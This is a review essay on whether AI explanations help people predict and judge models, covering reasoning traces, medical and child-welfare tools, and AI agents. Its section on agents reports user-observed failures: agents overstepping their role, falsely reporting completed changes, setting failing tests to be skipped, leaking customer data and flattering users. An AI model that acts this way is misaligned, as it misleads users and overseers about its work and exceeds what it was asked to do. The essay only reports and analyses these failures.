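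Palod and colleagues also call the two-sided explanation the only one that genuinely improved people's judgement. People judged significantly more accurately with it than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), but their overall accuracy was almost the same with the trace. They accepted about seven fewer wrong answers out of nearly a hundred with the two-sided explanation than with the trace, a difference that could easily be chance.

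Two-sided explanations still deserve a larger test. The group that saw them accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same share as the group that saw no explanation, so the arguments may have helped people choose which answers to doubt. They could have made people suspicious of every answer instead, because in the paper's example the argument against a correct answer just lists mistakes that someone could make on such a problem.

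The clearest finding is that the one-sided argument gave participants the strongest sense of understanding. In 83% of cases, they said it helped them see how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the trace. Yet the argument had the weakest connection to the AI's computation, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written it afterwards.

### Predicting the next answer

A user who can judge one answer may still be unable to predict the next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* had 28 people predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The two-point gain in accuracy may come from practice rather than the explanations, because participants always saw the explanations second.

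Participants' comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also determined the answer to the altered question. For example, one explanation mentioned a national programme of free and cheap school lunches, and a participant applied that fact to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a plausible detail misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

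Language models that took the same test gained much more from the explanations, between 15 and 32 points on average, though they could decline to guess and may have done so more often without an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise found that explanations help one model predict another's answers, and that a model's explanation of itself contains information an outside observer lacks. This is the best argument for treating self-written explanations as evidence about the model, since it suggests that the text carries information about behaviour, even if people can't easily extract it.

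A language model is a poor substitute for a human participant. On the questions that people answered, the language-model judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time.

### When good prose adds nothing

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, distinguish how good an explanation seems from how much it helps. In an earlier study, prose explanations made from SHAP values scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The 2026 study tested whether such prose improves performance on five tasks related to forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. All 2,730 judgments came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the prose.

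In the first task, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was, choosing from four ranges. They were right 36% of the time with only the forecast and its input data, 42% with SHAP scores and the forecaster's usual error added, and 39% with the prose added as well. The prose did not improve accuracy on any of the other tasks either. In a task with unusual input data, it appeared to make the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts. The paper also reports that text with no useful content raised the judges' confidence.

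The distinction between quality and usefulness is sound, but these results are weak evidence about people. The prose restated scores that the judges already had. A language model can easily read a table of SHAP scores, but a householder might not understand it until someone put it into words. The first task was also a poor test of understanding. A judge that always chose the second range, an error of 5% to 15%, would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the judges were in any condition.

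### Translations that users can check

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people knew where a system was likely to fail. Forty-five participants heard French passages and read a machine's English translation one sentence at a time, deciding which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate AI system then used the finished passage to answer a question. It could answer all 16 questions from a perfect translation, but errors in the machine's version made it fail on 11 of them.

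A correct answer earned 12 points, reduced in proportion to how many of the passage's sentences were sent away. In a four-sentence passage, each sentence sent away took off 3 points, so sending all four left nothing. The penalty for a wrong answer was 6 points. The best strategy was therefore to send only the sentence with the damaging error.

One group had no explanation. A second saw the system's transcript of the French, and a third saw suspected errors highlighted in the English.

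| Explanation | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People with highlighting got the most answers right but earned the least, because they tended to send away whatever was highlighted. The highlighting seemed to show them where the system fails, so they had little reason to learn this themselves. The highlighting was also unrealistically good, because the software that produced it had access to a correct English version.

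A transcript is a different sort of explanation because the system may not use it to produce the translation, so it may not describe the computation. But someone who knows some French can compare it with the recording and notice that the system got a word wrong. People with intermediate French scored 56.7 with transcripts and 30.0 without. Fluent speakers scored lower with transcripts (54.2) than without (71.0), perhaps because they listened less carefully. People with basic French also scored slightly lower with transcripts.

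Han and colleagues report that their key results are statistically significant, but the averages behind those results each come from only four to six people. The transcript group's overall lead of 2.9 points also depends partly on its mix of French levels, and it falls to 1.4 points if the three levels are weighted equally.

Participants with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice, mainly by learning to notice incomplete or unnatural sentences. They found it hardest to learn that the system was worse on sport than on science. They mostly learned how to judge individual outputs, and learned less about the system's strengths and weaknesses.

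### Checking an answer without knowing how the model found it

Transcripts suggest that an explanation can help even if it does not describe how the model works, as long as users can check it against something else. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. Palod and colleagues report a related finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

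Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, planted a single error in some of the solutions, and asked fifty people to find the errors. With plain step-by-step solutions, people located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the solutions began with a plan, they located only 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions. Yet more people preferred the format with the plan (26%) than the plain step-by-step format (22%).

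The false-alarm rates seem to correspond to about two people versus five, so the difference between them means little. The difference in finding errors is larger, although some planted errors may have been easier to spot than others. The solutions averaged about four steps, and many needed only arithmetic or simple logic. This may explain why people used the steps so well, while Palod and colleagues' participants, who had much longer traces and harder problems, accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

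Designers can make checking easier. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divides a solution into steps that each contain everything needed to check them. Users can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on, and correct it without discarding the work before it. Users rated this format as more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step text, but these ratings are not evidence that they found more errors. Users may also rarely check reasoning this way. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that ordinary users have no established way to inspect traces, partly because popular products often hide the intermediate steps.

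A user who finds a wrong sum in a model's explanation knows not to trust the conclusion, however the model reached it. But even a careful user cannot rule out a hidden reason by confirming that every step is correct. In Martens and colleagues' example of a refused loan, the hidden reason is the applicant's sex. To discover this, the bank would have to change her sex on the application and see whether the model's answer changed.

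### What users of agents need to predict

An agent built on a language model can carry out a long task by itself, such as editing a program or gathering information from many websites. Its user needs to predict how it will behave during the task, as well as whether the result will be right. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 types of failure in Reddit posts. The table lists questions, based on some of these failures, that a user should be able to answer before handing over a task.

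| Will the agent... | A failure that users reported |
|---|---|
| stay within its role? | Asked only for advice, it started rewriting the text |
| give a true account of what it did? | It reported a change to 15 files, but one had not been updated |
| achieve the goal as well as pass the test? | Told to make failing tests pass, it set them to be skipped |
| stop at the right time? | It got stuck in a loop and tried to stop itself 294 times |
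| keep information private? | It revealed customers' names and reservation times |

When an agent finishes a task, it usually reports what it did, which is a kind of post-hoc explanation. About 10% of the 6,623 failures that the researchers found on Reddit were false reports of this kind. Users can check these reports against the files, unlike accounts of the model's reasoning, but checking takes time that delegation was supposed to save.

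Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026, giving each of them short scenarios about five types of failure. Fifteen of the 17 people asked had used an agent that gave in to them despite evidence that they were wrong, but only one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information. Participants thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. Some serious failures may therefore be more common than users think, and a mental model built from experience will overrepresent minor failures that are easy to notice.

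The survey also shows that a test that relies on memory can miss a lot. Only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure when asked for an example before seeing any scenarios. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced it.

Long tasks make failures hard to trace, even for someone who reads every step. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), human annotators labelled each step of 2,620 agent runs as correct or incorrect and marked the first mistake. Current AI models could not locate that mistake, so users can't yet rely on a second model to find it. Warnings based on an agent's early uncertainty would not help much either. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that signs of uncertainty early in a research task do not predict whether the agent will fail, partly because it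 may switch to a different approach later.

A user's experience with one agent may also be a poor guide to another. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, agents forgot requirements such as a file format, carried on when they should have asked the user, and submitted work containing errors they had already detected. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed in different ways, so someone who has learned to watch for one agent's mistakes may watch for the wrong ones after switching to the other.

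None of these four studies of agents tests whether an explanation helps people predict what an agent will do. Researchers could adapt forward simulation to test this. They could show users an agent's plan, with or without an explanation, and ask whether the agent will request permission before it deletes a file or whether its final report will be true. They would then run the agent and compare its behavior with the users' predictions. The test would need to include many serious failures, because users are least likely to have noticed those in their own work.

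## Whether input from domain experts makes explanations work better

Most of the explanations described so far came from algorithms such as SHAP or from researchers, without input from people who do the work themselves. Many designers believe that explanations would work better if these domain experts contributed. Experts can contribute in three ways, each of which is supposed to help for a different reason.

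Domain experts can supply the concepts that an explanation uses. Dermatologists already know what "black dots at the edge" of a mole means, so the phrase leaves them less to guess than a heatmap does. Experts can also help design the way explanations are presented, which should stop developers from assuming knowledge that users don't have. They can also use an explanation to correct the model, for example by removing impossible measurements from its training data. This should improve the model, and the experts may learn how it works by seeing what each correction changes.

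### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, or ordinary moles. They listed the signs dermatologists look for. For example, grey patterns and black dots at the edge suggest melanoma, while a single pattern in a single colour suggests a nevus. Fourteen dermatologists then marked these signs in 3,611 images, and the researchers trained the system to detect them. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma, and its explanation lists the signs and outlines them in the image.

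A dermatologist could know this rule and still often be wrong about the system's next diagnosis. The rule should make the system unusually easy to predict, since she only has to count signs, but she has to count the same signs as the system, and even clinicians seldom agree on them. When clinicians chose signs for the same image, the average overlap between two of them was 0.28 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists), and the overlap between clinicians and the system was 0.27. By comparison, two people who each choose two signs and share one would score 0.5.

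In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first with only the system's diagnosis, and later with its explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi they diagnosed correctly, rose from 72.3% to 73.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the system's by about 18%.

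Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a larger gain with a more accurate version of the system. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Thirty-four people improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Each image counted for 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain of 2.8 points was less than half an image per person.

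The order of the two rounds could explain some of this gain. Everyone saw the diagnoses without explanations first, then saw the same images in the same sequence, with explanations, at least two weeks later. The researchers acknowledge that the first round may have affected the second, but cite studies in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. Those studies make it less likely that people remembered the moles, but they could still have improved with practice.

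The clinicians in the 2024 experiment also saw the explanations last and gained only 0.9 points, which is some evidence against a large practice effect but equally against a large effect of the explanations. Weighted by the number of participants, the average gain in the two experiments is about 1.7 points. If half of the dermatologists had seen the explanations first, the researchers could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations.

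Chanda and colleagues suggest that the later explanations worked better partly because they showed only the sign the system was most confident about, while the earlier ones listed every sign it detected. If so, that part of the improvement came from a change in presentation, since both experiments used dermatologists' concepts. Explanations may also have improved accuracy just by persuading people to follow the system more. In the cases included in the eye-movement analysis, dermatologists agreed with the system 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them.

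### Medical knowledge as a constraint on the explanation

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, experts influenced the explanations more directly. A neural network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients, and separate software explains each dose by scoring individual details, such as yesterday's blood sugar, and pairs of details. Three specialists reviewed these explanations and objected to any that contradicted medical knowledge. Engineers turned the objections into penalties, so that the software now looks for the scores that minimise

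mismatch with the dosing model + Σ (λ × violation of a medical rule)

where λ sets how much each rule counts. The dosing model itself did not change.

Suppose, using invented figures and an invented penalty, that the model lowers the dose by one unit when blood sugar rises, the opposite of what a doctor would do. The score that fits the model best is −1. If the penalty for a negative score is 3 × score², the software minimises (score + 1)² + 3 × score² and the score becomes −0.25, so the explanation looks more sensible but describes the model less accurately.

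In one of the study's examples, a patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which made no medical sense, while the final version showed it raising the dose. The original score may have been an estimation error, but if the model had made a medical mistake, users would not see it in the new explanation.

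Three endocrinologists compared the two versions on 40 cases without knowing which was which. They judged 52.5% of the items in the original explanations to be fully correct, compared with 74.3% in the final ones. This is close to the comparison needed to show that expert input helps, because both versions explained the same model and differed only in the medical rules. However, the endocrinologists were judging whether the explanations were medically sound, which is what the engineers had adjusted them to be. A separate test of how much the model depended on each input gave broadly similar results, but that kind of test can't show whether an input raises or lowers the dose.

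The penalties have a reasonable justification. The software estimates its scores from samples, so some of the odd ones are noise. The model also learned from doctors' doses, so medical knowledge is usually a good guide to what it does. But that knowledge misleads wherever the model departs from medical practice, and doctors most need to know about those cases. For example, if a medical rule had forced the heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment onto the lungs, nobody could have noticed from them that the biased model was relying on age.

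Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patient records. Their doses differed from those chosen by a panel of specialists by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 with the model's recommendation, and 0.89 with the recommendation and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant, and the clinicians again always saw the explanation last. Their average confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

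The researchers also replaced the explanations with scrambled ones in ten cases. The benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior clinicians, so the content of the explanations seems to matter. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the loss may just be lower confidence. The comparison with scrambled explanations also can't show that the final explanations were more useful than the original ones.

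The melanoma system has a related problem. The 2024 version derives its diagnosis from the signs, so an explanation that lists them gives the actual basis for the diagnosis. The researchers wanted to improve accuracy by also training the 2025 version on images that no dermatologist had annotated, so they gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs. Both outputs come from the same network and probably agree most of the time, but the system can now diagnose melanoma and list a genuine sign that played no part in the diagnosis. A dermatologist who checks the image will find the sign but can't tell whether the system used it.

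### Correcting a model through its explanations

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 people who had cared for diabetes patients to improve a model that predicts diabetes. Most were under 30, and they included nurses, paramedics and trainees. The training data covered 768 patients and had obvious faults, such as many implausible zeros. Participants had 15 minutes to remove measurements or patients from the data, or let the software correct common problems, and could retrain the model as often as they liked.

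One group saw explanations of the data, such as the spread of each measurement and the share of extreme values. Another saw explanations of the model, consisting of importance scores and simple decision rules. A third group saw both, and 16 of its 18 members made the model more accurate. The paper reports that 59.25% of the data group and 40% of the model group also did so. These labels may be swapped, because 59.25% fits only the size of the model group (16 of 27) and 40% fits only the size of the data group (10 of 25). The difference in accuracy between these two groups was not significant.

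People who improved the model more did not have more accurate mental models of it. The three groups did not differ significantly on a test of their mental models (p = 0.67) or in how well they thought they understood the system. Because the study had no baseline group, it can't show whether all three groups learned something or none did.

The advantage of seeing both kinds of explanation may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for not finishing the tasks or the questions. If the three groups started out about equal in size, the group that saw both kinds lost about 13 people, while the others lost about six and four. The group that saw both kinds also found the task the most demanding, so those who finished it may have been unusually capable or patient.

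The study had no comparison group of lay people, so it doesn't show that medical knowledge helped either, since anyone might be suspicious of a blood pressure of zero. In interviews with another 30 healthcare workers, many relied on their own knowledge to decide which measurements mattered and paid little attention to the model's importance scores. One said that some doctors might consider insulin important but nurses don't. An expert who removes a measurement because they consider it unimportant may make the model worse. Some participants worried about such mistakes and suggested that groups of colleagues should approve changes.

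### Collaboration that continues after the software is built

In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Simkute (2024) argues that explanations should come from continuing collaboration, rather than a single consultation, so that experts and developers learn what the other side knows and needs. The main evidence comes from four days at a large research centre, where Simkute interviewed four software developers, their team leader and five scientists, and watched the scientists use AI software that the developers had built.

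Much of the time, the scientists were just trying to get the software to run. The developers had assumed that anyone could use a command line, and one developer took the lack of complaints as a sign that people were managing. But a scientist said that people didn't like to admit they didn't understand something basic. The team leader saw some difficulty as a safeguard, because it would stop people who didn't know how the software worked from using it and getting terrible results without realising.

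Two of the five scientists worked closely with the developers and were more positive about the software. One of them said that the two groups could not communicate at all at first, and that it took about three months for their meetings to become productive. The developers also learned from working with scientists. One had refused to write a graphical interface, but reconsidered after hearing that the scientists wouldn't use the software without one. Another had worked alone on a tool for months, then found that the scientists now wanted something completely different.

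These are good reasons to talk to users early and often, but they are weaker evidence about explanations, because the scientists' main problem was running the software. The comparison is also between only two collaborators and three other people, and one of the collaborators already had some programming experience, though the other could not code on arrival. One scientist without support from the developers had learned to operate the software but not how the machine learning worked: "I am just understanding how to use the software." This scientist had a functional mental model but not a structural one. Simkute did not test whether the two collaborators had a better structural model.

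Designers can get experts' opinions more quickly by showing them several explanations and asking which they prefer. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals mostly preferred SHAP bar charts for routine use, with counterfactuals available on request for doubtful or high-stakes cases. These preferences are useful for planning a screen, but people may prefer the bar chart because it is familiar and quick to read, and still misread it.

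### The missing comparison

The two melanoma experiments compared expert-informed explanations with no explanation, so any benefit might come from having an explanation at all. The same is true of a chess study listed by Rong and colleagues, in which text containing domain knowledge improved performance. To find out what experts contribute, researchers need to compare expert-informed explanations with ones that differ only in using concepts chosen without experts, keeping the system, cases, length and layout the same.

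Format matters because explanations in experts' terms are often text, while the usual alternative is an image. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* reviewed 26 papers on explaining skin-cancer systems, of which 17 used images and eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) shows how comparing text with images can mislead. Members of the public and medical students felt they understood one attribution method better than SHAP, but the difference seemed to come mainly from a preference for text.

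*I-CEE* (2023) has a more suitable design, although it tests a different idea. Both groups saw explanations of an image classifier, but only one group saw explanations tailored to each user's expertise. Tailoring improved people's predictions of the classifier's output by 11.5% for traffic signs but had no significant effect for birds. Researchers could use the same design to compare concepts chosen by experts with concepts chosen by software.

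Such a study would need many participants. By a rough calculation from the 2025 melanoma results, it would take just over 90 dermatologists, each using both kinds of explanation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 points. Expert input presumably accounts for only part of that difference. If it accounted for half, the study would need over 370 dermatologists.

Existing experiments allow an indirect test. If explanations in experts' terms work because users already know the terms, they should help experienced users most. The 2024 melanoma experiment found a slight tendency in that direction, the 2025 one found no relationship with experience, and in the insulin study, junior clinicians gained the most. These results don't clearly support the idea, though the insulin study had only four clinicians at each level.

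A good study would also include explanations that use experts' terms but misdescribe the system, for example by pointing out a real sign of melanoma that had no effect on the diagnosis. If dermatologists diagnosed moles just as well with these explanations as with accurate ones, the explanations would be helping them examine the mole rather than understand the system. Asking the dermatologists to predict the system's next diagnosis would test whether they understand it.

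## What explanations miss when they ignore the work context

A dermatologist who uses a skin-cancer system may know that a mole has doubled in size since last year. The system receives only one photograph, so no description of its computation includes that fact. What else she needs to know depends on the work context, meaning the tasks, time limits, colleagues, rules and other information that surround the use of a system.

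### Four things a nurse needs to know about a risk score

Suppose a hospital's software estimates the chance that a patient will return within 30 days of going home. It estimates a 20% chance for an 82-year-old woman, and a feature attribution shows that the main reason is her three admissions in the past year. The attribution is correct, and the nurse who reads it understands it.

The nurse also needs to know what information the system lacks. The daughter who sorts the patient's pills every week is about to move abroad. If the system has no information about help at home, the nurse should treat 20% as too low. If it already accounts for the daughter's move, raising the score would count the move twice, as the investors in Bauer and colleagues' study seem to have done with competitiveness.

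It also matters exactly which outcome the score predicts (its target). The software learned from this hospital's records, so it predicts only returns to this hospital. Of 100 similar patients, 20 return here, six go to another hospital and four die at home. The score of 20% is correct, but 30 of the patients have a bad outcome.

Other people may rely on the score too. In this hospital's district, community nurses visit every patient who scores 25% or more. This patient will not get a visit, but she would if the score counted all 30 bad outcomes. A hospital nurse who thinks the score is only advice for herself has no reason to phone the community team.

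Finally, the nurse has to decide whether to delay the discharge, request a visit or ask the pharmacist to pack the pills by day. The attribution doesn't help her choose, because nobody can change how often the patient came in last year. A more complete explanation of the model wouldn't help either.

### How child-welfare workers taught themselves a risk tool

All four problems arise at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool gives each report of suspected abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. A call screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. To turn away a report that scores 18 or more, the supervisor must go through an override process. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed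 13 of the county's workers and watched 11 of them at work. Such tools are fairly common. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 survey in which 11 US states were using predictive analytics in child welfare.

The screen shows only the score, or a message that an investigation is mandatory. The county publishes details of the model online but told its own workers little about it, because officials feared workers would adjust the data to get the score they wanted.

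The workers therefore found their own ways to learn about the tool. They guessed scores before running it, which amounts to forward simulation with immediate feedback. They also discussed surprising scores with colleagues, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Their guesses were often accurate, but some of their beliefs about the tool were wrong.

| What workers believed | How the model worked |
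|---|---|
| More earlier reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
| A younger child raises the score | Largely correct |
| More people on the report raise the score | Correct for parents, alleged victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it |
| More contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct, but the model had stopped using welfare records in 2018, and records of neurotic disorders slightly lowered the score |
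| The allegation makes little difference (some workers) | Wrong: the model had used its broad category since 2018 |

The mistake about the number of children is understandable because larger families often have more adults and more records, which do raise the score. A list of the model's inputs, showing whether each raises or lowers the score, would correct most of these errors, but it might also have the effect the county feared. One worker, who correctly believed that the type of allegation counted, was reluctant to enter many allegations if they would raise the score unfairly.

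A list of inputs would not replace what the workers knew about the families. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, which raises the score without showing that the child is in danger. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the tool included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low because the tool had no record of a visiting relative who worried the caller.

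The workers also disagreed with the tool's prediction target. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted outcomes two years ahead. One screener pointed out that only the agency can remove children, so the agency's involvement inevitably raises the risk of removal.

Allegheny County's human services department states that screeners always keep their discretion over the score (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). But several workers believed that management would object if they overrode mandatory investigations too often, and some said they had followed scores against their own judgement. Kawakami and colleagues watched one worker switch to recommending an investigation because of a score that was high, but not high enough to make an investigation mandatory. Researchers who measured trust by how often workers agreed with the tool would have mistaken this kind of agreement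 for trust.

The caseworkers who investigate never see the score, so one supervisor found it hard to explain to them why they had been given a case. In the field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), investigators had no access to a similar tool either. Workers in Allegheny County also had no guidance on middling scores and generally ignored them.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The tool there did not use parents' criminal records, but workers assumed it did. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. Across 207 reports, the researchers found only two decisions that a high score had changed.

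They also found no significant relationship between the scores and the decisions to investigate (p = 0.72). The estimate is imprecise, and by a rough calculation the odds of an investigation could still be three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. But if the workers and the tool had been judging the same thing, they should often have agreed even if nobody had looked at the score. The workers were judging the current report, and the tool used no information from it.

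### What developers leave out

Developers could tell users much of this, but few seem to think of it. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 graduate students, most of whom had experience in data science or software engineering, to write explanations for an imaginary medical device that takes images of the eye and grades diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) from 0 to 4. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Each participant had about eight hours to write general information about the device and an explanation of a single result.

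In the first experiment, 124 people received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. Some versions were one sentence long, while others added a detailed list of requirements. The stated purpose was either effective collaboration between people and AI or the dignity of individuals, and some versions had no stated purpose. In the second experiment, all 70 people received the detailed requirements, and their grade depended on following them. The researchers told this group to write a handbook for nurses and a handout for patients.

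Overall, 66% of participants did not connect their explanations to the wider system, its purpose or the work of the clinic. Some reported the model's accuracy for different groups of patients without telling nurses which groups needed extra care. Few told patients what the result meant for them or what to do next. Yet in the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of single results included a marked-up image of the eye, often with no advice on how to read it.

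The policy's length and purpose made little difference. Grading improved compliance with almost every requirement, but only 47% of the graded participants explained how to report misuse or harm, and 20% stated what personal data the device had used. Graded participants also paid more attention to the wider system, mainly in the handbooks, but about 24% of the handbooks and 79% of the handouts still left it out. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the requirements on harms and reporting made even people who were doing the minimum to comply think beyond the model. The explanations did not become easier for nurses or patients to understand.

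Grading may not explain all of the improvement, because the second group took the course in a different semester and knew exactly who their readers were. The researchers also relied on their own judgment of the explanations instead of testing them on nurses and patients. The experiments therefore show what developers leave out, but not how much less accurate these omissions make users' mental models. The participants had no access to clinicians, so developers at a medical company might do better.

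### Eighteen months in a children's clinic

Access to clinicians helps developers only if they can find out what the clinicians need. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a Norwegian team developing software that uses a three-minute video to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations would make them trust the model, but the clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups.

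The team then tried the software with three clinicians and nine infants, showing its estimate only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. At first, the team gave no explanation and waited to see what the clinicians would ask. The estimate for the first infant was 1%, and the clinicians agreed and asked nothing. They were slightly worried about the second infant, but the estimate was again 1%. One clinician asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video, to find out if she and the model were "thinking alike".

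The developers found a way to answer her by watching the clinicians settle a disagreement. One clinician had noticed signs of cerebral palsy that the other two had not. She replayed ten seconds of the video until they saw the signs too, and explained almost nothing. The team therefore added a graph of the estimated risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could find the stretches with high estimates and rewatch them.

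The model estimated the third infant's overall risk at 8%, with higher estimates near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs. For the eighth infant, the model estimated 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them rewatched the video and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not score very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

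The developers were surprised that the graph was enough. They had expected to need methods such as SHAP and LIME because they wanted to know which patterns the model had found and assumed that clinicians did too.

The graph suits the clinicians' work because it shows them what to do next. Like a heatmap, however, it shows where the model responded but not what it responded to. The clinicians saw a clenched fist, but the model may have detected something else. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may imagine that the model reasons as they do and then give its estimates too much weight. When the model disagreed about the eighth infant, one clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?"

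It is also unclear whether she had missed anything, since doctors can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only between the ages of one and two. The study shows that the graph made clinicians willing to use the model, but not that they learned when the model was wrong. Two of the paper's authors were also among the people studied, and one of them may profit from the software. Replaying videos also takes time, so a hospital that bought the software to save time could be disappointed.

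### Explaining as work for several people

The three clinicians usually interpreted the graph together. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that explaining AI is generally teamwork, and that managers have to set aside time for it during normal work. One of his examples is a pump manufacturer whose software flags unusual sensor readings from customers' pumps. Data analysts work out which readings caused an alert, and service technicians judge whether they indicate a fault or something rare but harmless. Once they understand the alert, they add a rule to simpler software that can show people why it issued a warning. Someone also has to explain the problem to the customer.

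The nurse's hospital would need a similar exchange. Its analysts know what the score predicts, the nurse knows about the daughter, and the community team knows whom it can visit. Better software alone will not bring these facts together if the ward staff have no time for a phone call.

Herrmann bases this argument on two companies that use AI to plan maintenance. He interviewed four people at one of them, a car manufacturer that was still introducing its system. The cases show how people can share the work of explaining, but not that people who share it have more accurate mental models. Allegheny County's workers pooled their knowledge and still got the number of children wrong, so a team also needs someone who knows the model.

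Ehsan and colleagues propose showing users how their coworkers acted on a system's past outputs. The nurse might see, for example, that a coworker had requested a visit for a patient with a score of 20% because the patient lived alone. This would remind her what the score leaves out and give her an idea of what to do.

But colleagues' decisions can also mislead. Some of Allegheny County's workers followed scores because they felt watched, and a record of their decisions would make them appear to agree with the scores. Recording their reasons would help only if they felt free to give the real ones. Child-welfare screeners feared that a related design in *Sibyl* (2021), which showed what had happened in similar past cases, would lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies, so the designers left it out of the decision tool. County officials thought it could still be useful afterwards, for investigating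 unusual predictions.

### Thin evidence and crowded screens

Most of this evidence is qualitative and comes from a handful of workplaces. Interviews and observation can show that workers lacked a particular fact and how they managed without it, but not how common such gaps are or whether filling them would make mental models more accurate. None of these studies compared explanations with and without the work context.

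One quantitative finding supports the interviews. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) analysed past decisions in Allegheny County and, as Kawakami and colleagues report, found that workers reliably overrode erroneous scores. The suggested reason was that workers checked the scores against information the tool lacked, which Kawakami and colleagues later saw them do. The workers had no explanation of the scores, so knowing the case can help people catch errors even if they know little about the model.

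Knowing what a system lacks can also give people an excuse to ignore it. Douglas County's workers had learned in training that the score did not use information from the current report. They brought up its lack of context when they disagreed with a score, but Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question a score they agreed with.

Adding context to a screen doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Douglas County's screen showed the score beside a chart of how often children with each score were later removed from home. Of the children with the highest score, 20, 35% were removed, so most stayed at home. This would surprise anyone who took 20 out of 20 to mean that removal was nearly certain, but the workers discussed only the score. Martens and colleagues also list excessive detail as a cause of bad explanations.

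A nurse could learn some of the context in training, such as what a score predicts and who else uses it, because it is the same for every patient. Training is not foolproof, since Douglas County's workers had three hours of it and some admitted that they had not read the materials. Reminders of what the system lacks and what to do next are more useful on the screen, where they could replace something less helpful.

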